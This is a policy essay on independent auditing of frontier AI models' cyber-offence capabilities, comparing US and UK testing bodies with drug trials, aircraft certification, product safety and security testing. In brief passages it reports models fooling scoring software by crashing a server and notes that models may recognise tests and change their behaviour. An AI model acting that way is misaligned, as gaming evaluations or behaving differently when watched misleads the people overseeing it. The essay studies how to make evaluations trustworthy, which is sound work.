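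Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, that standard terms stop those companies from narrowing the scope of the work, and that cooling-off periods limit how quickly people can move between an auditor and a company it has audited. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on these companies. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the auditors. The money would still come from the industry, but no single company could punish an auditor by switching to another.

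Cooling-off periods would exclude some of the few people who know how to test a frontier model's hacking ability, since many of them learned by working at a developer. A strict ban could leave an independent auditor without the expertise to spot poor elicitation.

### Who sets the threshold, and who applies it

The order avoids the problem of a paying client but concentrates power within government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes.

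If the NSA designates one developer's model but not a rival's similar model, the rival's model might be weaker, the agency might have failed to draw out its full capabilities, or officials might have changed the threshold between the two decisions. When separate bodies set and apply the standard, the one applying it has to work from a written version, so any change to the standard leaves a record.

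The order's wording is not quite as clear as the objection suggests. The sentence that gives the NSA director the final decision could refer to the threshold, to individual models, or to both, though the Federation's reading is a natural one. Three departments share responsibility for building the benchmark, and the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. But consultation within one administration is a fairly weak check.

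Its remedy is to use federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit institutions that work mainly for a government sponsor, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme in which independent assessors examine cloud services before an agency authorises their use.

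This would give a second group of experts the chance to find errors, but would take some time and money. The second group would not be fully independent of the NSA, because the centres the Federation names work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. The centres would have little reason to please OpenAI or Anthropic, but somewhat more reason to avoid a public dispute with their sponsor.

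The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. There are none, so a company that is refused early access can't tell what it failed to do. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that an administration could give one political party's committee early access and refuse the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but such favouritism would be hard to detect without published criteria.

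### Who may publish, and who supervises

AISI publishes its results on closed American models and has disclosed embarrassing problems with its own testing, such as the July incident. This record is probably the best evidence of its independence. But AISI is part of a government department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and ministers could change AISI's priorities.

CAISI has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and that director had replaced one who held the job for only days. The center published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. The Associated Press reported in November that it was still not publishing them.

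CAISI's staff have also been drawn closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree that CAISI staff were to report to the White House.

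Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry, though no altered finding has come to light. Less visible influence is easier to imagine. The center might test Chinese models thoroughly and American ones briefly, or finish a critical report that is never released. Outsiders would see only that testing was brief or that no report had appeared, which could also have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of staff.

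Others think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more influence and money. A small unit deep inside the Commerce Department may struggle to get a president's attention, and its results are of little use if nobody with power reads them. This is a reasonable case for having the center brief the White House, but the center can do that without the White House supervising its staff or deciding what they publish.

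The new reporting line also makes the two American routes less independent of each other. Under the order, the NSA director must consult Cairncross and Kratsios, who is also the president's science adviser, among others. The same two officials would therefore have a say in both CAISI's and the NSA's verdicts on a model, so agreement between the agencies would not be fully independent confirmation.

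Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants oversight to sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". But CAISI belongs to a civilian department and still stopped publishing. The agency would also need secure funding, a duty to publish and a director whom the White House could not easily remove.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Funding and supervision affect whether a tester wants to report honestly. Even an honest tester can be wrong if the developer has withheld or falsified information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what a tester receives.

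The scale runs from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Only the first two levels are feasible so far. AAL-2 auditors see more internal information than AAL-1 auditors and examine the organisation itself more closely, so they can compare one source with another.

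Suppose a company announces that its model failed all 20 of its internal hacking tests and so remains below a threshold. An AAL-1 auditor might read the company's account of the tests and repeat a few of them. If the company had run 25 tests and left out five that the model passed, the auditor would probably not find out. An AAL-2 auditor who also examined computing records and interviewed staff would have a fair chance of noticing the missing five. To rule out a determined cover-up, an auditor would need records that cover every place the company might have run the model and that the company could not alter or bypass.

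Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 is a low standard for a claim that a model is safe to release, but it is often enough for a claim that a model is dangerous, because a developer can't easily fake a successful attack on a network that the tester built.

None of the American arrangements specifies a level. A company could therefore meet its December deadline, and say it had an independent safety auditor, whether the auditor read documents for two weeks or worked on site for a year with a staff login.

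### The case for keeping results secret

There are good reasons to keep some of this work from the public. If the NSA published its benchmark, the tasks would end up in training data and later scores would mean much less. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train or present a model so that it scored just below it. The benchmark may also contain attack methods or unfixed flaws that criminals and foreign governments would want. Even if only the result were published, an attacker could use it to choose which model to steal.

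These reasons are strong for the tasks, the solutions and any real vulnerabilities, and reasonable for the exact threshold. They hardly apply to the number of days the government gets, the officials who take part, or the criteria for trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that Nolan quotes, describes the framework as a rulebook for protecting the public and argues that it can't work if only the companies know what is in it.

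Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. AISI disclosed that a router error gave models a head start in Zero Energy, so outsiders can discount that result. In CAISI's tests, some models fooled the scoring software by crashing a server. A classified benchmark could easily have similar faults. The developers and officials who received its results might then act on wrong results, and nobody else could point out the problem.

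The agencies could publish a good deal without revealing the test itself. For each model, they could state whether it was designated, which checkpoint they tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many runs they made, and how long they had. They could hold back anything sensitive until developers had fixed the flaws involved. Cleared experts from outside the NSA could check the classified part.

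The agencies could also publish a hash of the benchmark, as Anthropic does for unfixed flaws. If the government declassified the benchmark years later, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that it hadn't been changed. Until then, the public would still have to trust the result.

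## How medicine checks a manufacturer's claim

Drug companies also test their own products and profit from good results. But an American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence and approved it, and the agency has detailed rules on what counts as evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) defines the purpose of a trial as distinguishing the drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that gets better by itself, the placebo effect (patients improving because they expect to) and biased observation.

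### From the laboratory to the market

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA its results and its plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to review them. The FDA's *Step 3* describes the phases that follow. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find out how much of it the body can tolerate. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients, mainly to learn more about side effects and to plan the next phase. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works, usually on 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years.

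Testing a drug on a few people first limits how many a bad dose can harm, and the larger trials that follow make it less likely that a chance result is mistaken for a benefit. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25–30% of those pass the third, so 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three.

Before a trial starts, the company writes a protocol. FDA's *New drug, antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 4* requires it to include the study's purpose, the estimated number of patients, the kind of control group and the steps to limit bias. Researchers also register the main outcome in a public database, which makes it harder to pick the best result afterwards. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking good on any one outcome, a company that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of the drug looking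 good on at least one.

The control group shows what would have happened without the drug. Its members may get a placebo, a different dose, an established treatment or nothing. Random assignment guards against one group starting out healthier, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Blinding, or hiding who got which treatment, keeps patients' hopes and doctors' expectations from influencing the results.

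In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee looks at the results for each group while the company stays blinded. The committee can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm or its benefit is already clear. This protects patients and prevents the company from ending the trial when the results happen to look good. A researcher who checks the data at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as an ordinary 5% test looks positive, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there.

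The FDA then does its own analysis. Its reviewers include a statistician, and they can rerun the company's calculations from data on individual patients, which helps them catch mistakes and choices of method that make the drug look better. Inspectors check the trial's records for invented or missing data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can refuse approval if those responsible for a study block an inspection or won't hand over reserve samples of the drug they used. After approval, researchers use Phase 4 studies of several thousand patients to look for side effects too rare to show up in earlier trials.

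The FDA used to expect two successful trials before approving a drug, but in February 2026 two of its leaders announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the new default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, acknowledge that a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that scientists now understand drugs well enough for biological evidence to replace the second trial, and that two badly designed trials offer little protection. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

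The argument is hard to apply to AI, whatever its merits for drugs. Nobody can yet trace a frontier model's hacking ability through its internals the way a biologist can trace a drug's effect on its target. A second, independent test is therefore more valuable for a model than for a well-understood drug.

### The nearest counterparts in AI testing

| Step in medicine | Nearest counterpart in AI testing | What is missing |
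|---|---|---|
| Trial phases | Early access for selected partners | A rule that a model must pass one stage before the next |
| Registered outcome | Capability thresholds written in advance | A public register of tasks, budgets and numbers of runs |
| Control group | Human baselines, or an older model in the same harness | Enough people, and measured rather than estimated times |
| Random assignment | Trials of people with and without AI help | Regular use |
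| Blinding | Automatic scoring | A way to stop the model from recognising a test |
| Data monitoring committee | Live monitoring of risky tests | Independence from the tester, and control over early looks at results |
| Regulator's own analysis | Government testers' own runs | A general right to the developer's raw results |
| Inspections | Embedded assessors and proposed audits | A settled right to see all the relevant records |
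| Surveillance after approval | Retesting, and checks on reported flaws | A common system for counting harm |

Blinding is especially difficult in tests of AI models. Patients who can't tell a placebo from the drug have no reason to behave differently depending on which they received. A model that notices it is being tested may change its behaviour, and testers have no equivalent of a placebo to prevent this. They can at least hide the model's identity from anyone who judges its work.

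Medicine's practice of keeping reserve samples would be much easier to adopt for AI. A developer could keep the exact checkpoint behind each published claim, along with the harness and settings, and let an approved tester run it later. This would prevent confusion like that over the two versions of Mythos Preview.

### How sponsorship shifts results

Even with these protections, drug trials tend to favour whoever pays for them. The standard evidence is a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials.

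Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rates the evidence for this as low-quality. The evidence on reported harms is too limited to show whether sponsored studies differ from others.

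The reviewers could not explain the gap with the usual checks for bias. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random assignment and follow-up, and better on blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). A trial can therefore pass a methods checklist and still mislead. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question and which results it reports.

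To account for the possibility that companies pay to test better drugs, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

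Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective, and was 73% more likely to be the best drug in the trial, when its own manufacturer was the sponsor. Most of the effect came from publication bias, since manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when their drug did well. The effect was smaller after leading journals began requiring registration in 2005, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

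The same method would work for AI. Researchers could collect cases where a developer and an outsider ran the same checkpoint on the same benchmark, and measure the average gap between their results. The gap might be less consistent than in medicine, because a drug company nearly always wants a positive result, while an AI developer can gain from making its model look either more or less dangerous. Publication bias may still be the most useful thing to check for, because developers can leave out unfavourable tests.

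### A preregistered test of "as good as an expert"

Suppose a developer claims that its model is as good as professional penetration testers at taking over a hardened company network. A third-party tester could register this plan before the first run:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Retrieving the main administrator's secret within 40 hours, without leaving the test network |
| Model | One frozen checkpoint with safeguards off, a fixed harness and a fixed token budget |
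| Comparator | Professionals with at least five years' experience, the same tools and starting point, $200 an hour and a bonus for success |
| Assignment | 95 professionals assigned at random to five networks, 19 on each, and 19 model runs on each network |
| Scoring | A reviewer checks each success without being told whether a person or the model achieved it |
| Standard for success | The 95% interval must rule out the model's success rate being 20 or more percentage points below the professionals' |
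| Stopping rule | Nobody compares the groups until all 190 attempts finish, but a safety monitor can stop the trial if an agent acts outside the test network |

The sample size depends on how large a gap the trial must rule out. If p is the success rate expected in both groups and d is the largest acceptable gap, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

attempts. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of supporting the claim if the two groups really are equal. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, n is 95. With only ten attempts in each group, the trial could reliably rule out only a gap of about 61 points, which would hardly support a claim of equality. The ARTEMIS trial had ten professionals.

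If the model and the professionals each succeeded in 57 of 95 attempts, the interval for the difference would run from about 14 percentage points worse to 14 better, and the claim would pass. If the model succeeded in only 48, it could be up to 24 points worse, and the claim would fail. Failing wouldn't prove that the model was worse, since the interval would still include zero.

The American drug rule addresses another weakness of "as good as" claims. Two drugs can perform equally because both work or because neither does, so a company that claims equality must show that its trial could have detected a difference. Likewise, if everyone broke into all five networks, or nobody broke into any, matching the experts wouldn't show that the model had their skill. The tester could add a third group of less experienced people, whom the professionals should beat. If they didn't, the trial couldn't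 support the claim about the model.

The professionals' basic pay would come to $760,000. That is a lot for an AI test, but Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million. Building five good networks might be harder than finding the money, since AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. Even a clear result would apply only to networks like those five.

### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

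One study has already used much of this method to test a dangerous capability, though in biology and with people as the subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers.

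Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together resembled producing a virus, using non-pathogenic materials. They had no instructor and had to work out which materials they needed. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

Participants knew whether they had AI help, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together before assessment. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the standard for one core task because participants had received only small volumes of material. They made this change before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one side.

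Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI help cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

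The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers added a statistical model that combined all the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

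The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

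The funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though neither controlled the design. Advance registration and public analysis code make it harder for such ties to influence the result, but an outside board with no funders on it would have been better.

The trial's biggest limit today is the age of the models it tested. It ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By December 2026, the models were well over a year old. Such findings can go out of date quickly, as RAND found when a coding agent solved the hacking challenges that had defeated most novices using 2025 chatbots. Laboratory work may change more slowly because somebody still has to handle the cells, but the trial doesn't show what a novice could do with a current model.

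### What the analogy with medicine can supply

Philosophers have argued about how much AI testing can learn from medicine. In 2019 Alex John London pointed out that doctors rely on many drugs without fully understanding how they work. What they know about these drugs comes largely from associations between treatment and recovery, so it resembles what we know about machine-learning models. Medical researchers manage this uncertainty with careful trials, so AI developers might do the same.

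*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) calls this a "generative" analogy. A predictive analogy would imply that trials must work for AI because they work for drugs. A generative one only suggests a research strategy, which may fail. Biologists got useful methods from treating DNA as a code, for example, but physicists' attempt to treat atoms as vortices failed.

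Ratti and Zuchowski suggest borrowing the way medicine assembles information about the conditions under which a drug works. To use a molecule as a treatment, doctors need to know the dose, the timing, which patients it suits and which outcomes it improves. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar "learning ensemble" for an AI system, covering the conditions under which it works, its measured performance and its intended use. With this information, someone can judge whether the system is reliable in its original setting and whether a new setting is similar enough.

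Medical researchers also look for the limits beyond which a drug stops working. Testers could do the same with a hacking model by lowering the token budget or strengthening a network's defences until the model fails. A company would learn more about its own risk from that than from another perfect score on one network. Ratti and Zuchowski offer a framework but don't test whether using it leads to better decisions.

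### A product that keeps changing

American rules require the drug in a trial to have a standard identity, strength and purity. AI models are much less stable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the participants with AI help were allowed to use them.

Medicine has also had to deal with changing products, because hospitals now use AI. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are reporting guidelines for trials of medical AI, the first for the protocol and the second for the finished report. Under both, researchers should state which version of the system they tested. If the model later changes, readers can then see that the old result is about an earlier version. Ratti and Zuchowski note that SPIRIT-AI also covers who should use the system, the quality of the data it needs and how its output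 should affect decisions.

A manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan when it authorises the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

A similar plan for a hacking model might let the developer adjust its filters or harness, as long as it reran a fixed set of tests each time. If the success rate rose by more than ten points, the model could go back to an outside tester. This would suit small updates, but a new generation of models would need a full new test because the developer can't describe their abilities in advance.

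The tests can change as well. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss AI judges, which are models that grade other models' work. In one audit of medical note-taking software, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend freezing the judge's whole configuration before testing, and treating any update to the underlying model as a new judge, even if its name stays the same. They also recommend comparing old and new systems on a sealed set of cases. Once developers use the results to improve the system, that set is no longer an independent test. The same rule would be sensible for private cyber ranges.

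### Attacks that nobody can randomise

A tester can randomly assign volunteers to use an AI model in a laboratory, but nobody can ethically give a model without safeguards to a random half of a group of criminals and count the companies they break into. Researchers have to use stand-ins such as simulated networks, or observe real attacks without controlling who uses AI. Attackers who choose to use AI may already be more skilled, so simply comparing them with other attackers could make the model look more helpful than it is.

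Randomising help for defenders would be easier. If more open-source projects volunteered for an AI scanning service than it could handle, the service could choose at random which to scan first. Researchers could then compare how many serious flaws those projects fixed with how many the projects still waiting fixed. Because the two groups would differ only by chance before the scan, the comparison would separate the service's effect from this year's general rise in bug-hunting.

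Even a perfect trial usually measures an average effect, but security often depends on the exceptions. If AI help made no difference to 99 novices but enabled one to carry out a serious attack, the average would barely change. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

Drug regulators assume that a drug doesn't work until a trial shows that it does, because selling a useless drug harms patients. With dangerous capabilities, the more serious mistake is to treat a dangerous model as harmless. If evaluators assumed that a model was harmless until somebody proved otherwise, a small trial with no significant result could make a dangerous model look safe. A developer that claims its model is below a capability threshold should therefore have to rule out a worrying level of ability, just as a drug company that claims two drugs are equally good must rule out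 a large difference between them.

### Choosing the right outcome

Randomisation helps show what caused a result, but it can't show that the researchers measured the right thing. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish a system's immediate output from the purpose it is supposed to serve. They discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. The prediction reflected the records, because hospitals treated those patients aggressively and most survived. But it was useless for deciding who needed urgent care, since the low death rate depended on that care.

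The immediate output of a hacking test is the captured secret. People fear an attacker stealing data, shutting down a hospital or staying hidden for months. A hundred more successful runs on Zero Energy would make the estimated success rate more precise but would not test for any of these harms.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) explains that if two explanations predict the same observations, collecting more observations of the same kind can't show which is right. A model might take over a network every time because it is a skilled attacker in general, or because it is unusually good with the kind of Windows system on that network. Both explanations predict success on the next run, so the tester would have to try a different kind of network to tell them apart.

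## Lessons from aviation, product testing and security testing

Drug regulators analyse a company's trial data themselves. Aviation regulators leave much of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers, which is closer to how AI developers test their models now.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to check parts of the design on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA. The agency is meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and check anything new or critical to safety itself.

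Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS, which could act on the readings of a single sensor, pushed the nose down.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the agency approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). These figures count every task equally, so they don't show how much of the safety-critical work Boeing took over. The amount of delegation can't explain the 737 MAX failure by itself, because in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and the death rate on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% over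 two decades.

A bigger problem was that important information never reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

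In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised employees agreed to the plan. Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the request didn't know about the redesign.

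Much of this was within the rules. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Boeing had no duty to report the ten-second result. An AI developer could likewise give a tester everything on an agreed list but withhold its most worrying result because the list didn't mention it. The agreement would need to cover any result that contradicts the developer's claim, and any change to the model after testing begins.

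Boeing's own survey from November 2016 shows how hard it was for its employees to represent the regulator. Among the more than 520 respondents, 39% of the authorised employees said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. Some 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive later pointed out that 97% understood how to report pressure, but knowing the procedure doesn't help employees much if they are afraid to use it. The survey measured perceptions and doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision about the MAX.

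The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its harsher judgements of Boeing are open to dispute. But the survey figures are Boeing's own, and the delegation figures come from the department's watchdog.

The regulator's staff also felt pressure. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety organisation in 2020, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes managers overruling the FAA's technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on the MAX's rudder cables. After the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, and staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests. An AI tester that lets the developer's staff help run a test risks the same influence, even if the tester designed the test.

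After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but passed a law requiring extensive changes to the programme and its oversight, as Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a 2022 policy that protects authorised employees from interference by their employers. An expert panel later made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and other safety-critical areas before approving the smaller MAX-7 in August.

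The FAA has also found a practical way to decide when to trust a manufacturer again. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the last check on each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable in both sets of weeks, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing certify all of them. Boeing knew which weeks were its own, so it could have been more careful in them. The comparison also covered only whether each aircraft was built properly, so it did not test for design faults like the one in MCAS.

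An AI tester could adapt this method by repeating a random half of a developer's hacking tests. If its results matched the developer's across several models, the tester could repeat fewer tests. It should still run its own tests of any new ability, because a developer that has reported accurate results on familiar tasks may still miss a new danger.

### Product safety

For many ordinary products, European law lets the maker declare that its own product meets the legal requirements. The maker tests the product, writes a technical file, signs the declaration and adds the CE mark. If a defective product injures someone, the maker may have to pay compensation. A new EU directive extends this liability explicitly to software, including AI, for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

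Liability gives a maker a reason to be careful if victims can trace the harm to the product. Victims can often trace a fire to a toaster, but tracing a cyberattack to an AI model is much harder because they may never learn which model the attacker used. A court may also blame the attacker instead of the developer. Liability for injuries also does little about exaggerated capability claims that harm nobody.

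Riskier products, such as hip implants, need an outside check as well. Governments designate organisations called notified bodies to do this, and the maker chooses one and pays it. The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, but not for general-purpose models.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse showed how such a check can fail. It filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the implants or the business records that could have shown what silicone the company was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

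The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though it had to act on signs of a problem. Newer EU rules for medical devices require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. For an AI auditor, logs of computing use would be the equivalent of the purchase records.

American law requires makers of children's products to have them tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. These laboratories must be accredited, which means another body has checked their competence. Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure identical samples and compare results. A laboratory whose result is far from the others probably has a faulty method.

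AI testers could do the same by each running the same model checkpoint on the same cyber range with their own harness. If one tester got 2 successes in 20 runs and the others got about 15, the first had probably done a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities. Such comparisons would be especially useful before anyone relied on a tester's finding that a model was below a capability threshold.

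### An overseer for auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding payment.

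PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers. In the 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits they reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. The accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors pick many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But someone who read only the audit opinions could not have told which audits were deficient.

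The overseer must keep secret which audits it plans to inspect. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm reworked some of its files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The PCAOB also withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls from the public if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

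Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government. Such a body could spot-check a tester's published results without warning, reading the transcripts and rerunning some of the tests. It might find cheating that an automated judge had missed, or failures caused by a broken test harness.

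### Three kinds of security testing

Penetration tests are the most familiar outside checks in computer security. The client usually pays for the test, decides which systems the testers may attack, and owns the report. Customers may see a short letter saying that a test took place, but the public rarely sees anything. This works well for a company that wants to find its own weaknesses, but the test is poor evidence for outsiders because the client may have excluded its weakest system or given the testers only three days.

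The Bank of England's CBEST scheme gives the client less control. Regulators help set the scope, accredited firms imitate the attackers most likely to target that bank, and most of the bank's security staff don't know a test is under way. The bank still pays for the test, but the regulators see the results, and the public gets a summary of common weaknesses that doesn't name any banks. An AI tester could use a similar exercise to find out whether defenders would notice an attack by a model, which AISI's Zero Energy range did not test. The defenders would have to be unaware of the attack, because people who expect one watch more closely.

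Laboratory validation of cryptographic products has much clearer rules. The American and Canadian governments jointly run a programme that validates the parts of a product that encrypt data. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its product against a public standard, and government staff review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, which anyone can look up online. American federal agencies may not rely on unvalidated products to protect sensitive data, so a vendor whose product fails loses those sales but can still sell it to other customers.

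Vendors know the standard in advance, but this does little harm because, in one part of the process, the tester supplies fresh inputs and checks that the product's outputs exactly match the correct ones. A vendor can't memorise the answers, and the easiest way to pass is to implement the method correctly. Hacking tests have no complete set of correct answers to check against.

A certified product can still be insecure. In 2017, researchers found that widely used Infineon chips created encryption keys with a hidden pattern, which made it possible to work out some of the private keys. Products with these chips had passed both the American programme and a demanding international scheme. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

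A certificate also covers only a specific version. If the vendor fixes a flaw, the new version may need to be validated again, and customers may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. AI developers would face this problem more often because they update their models far more frequently.

Antivirus tests are the closest match to public AI benchmarks. Laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST collect recent malicious files, add harmless ones to measure false alarms, and publish scores for each product. Vendors often pay to take part. They know the general method but not which files will be used, and they can dispute results before publication.

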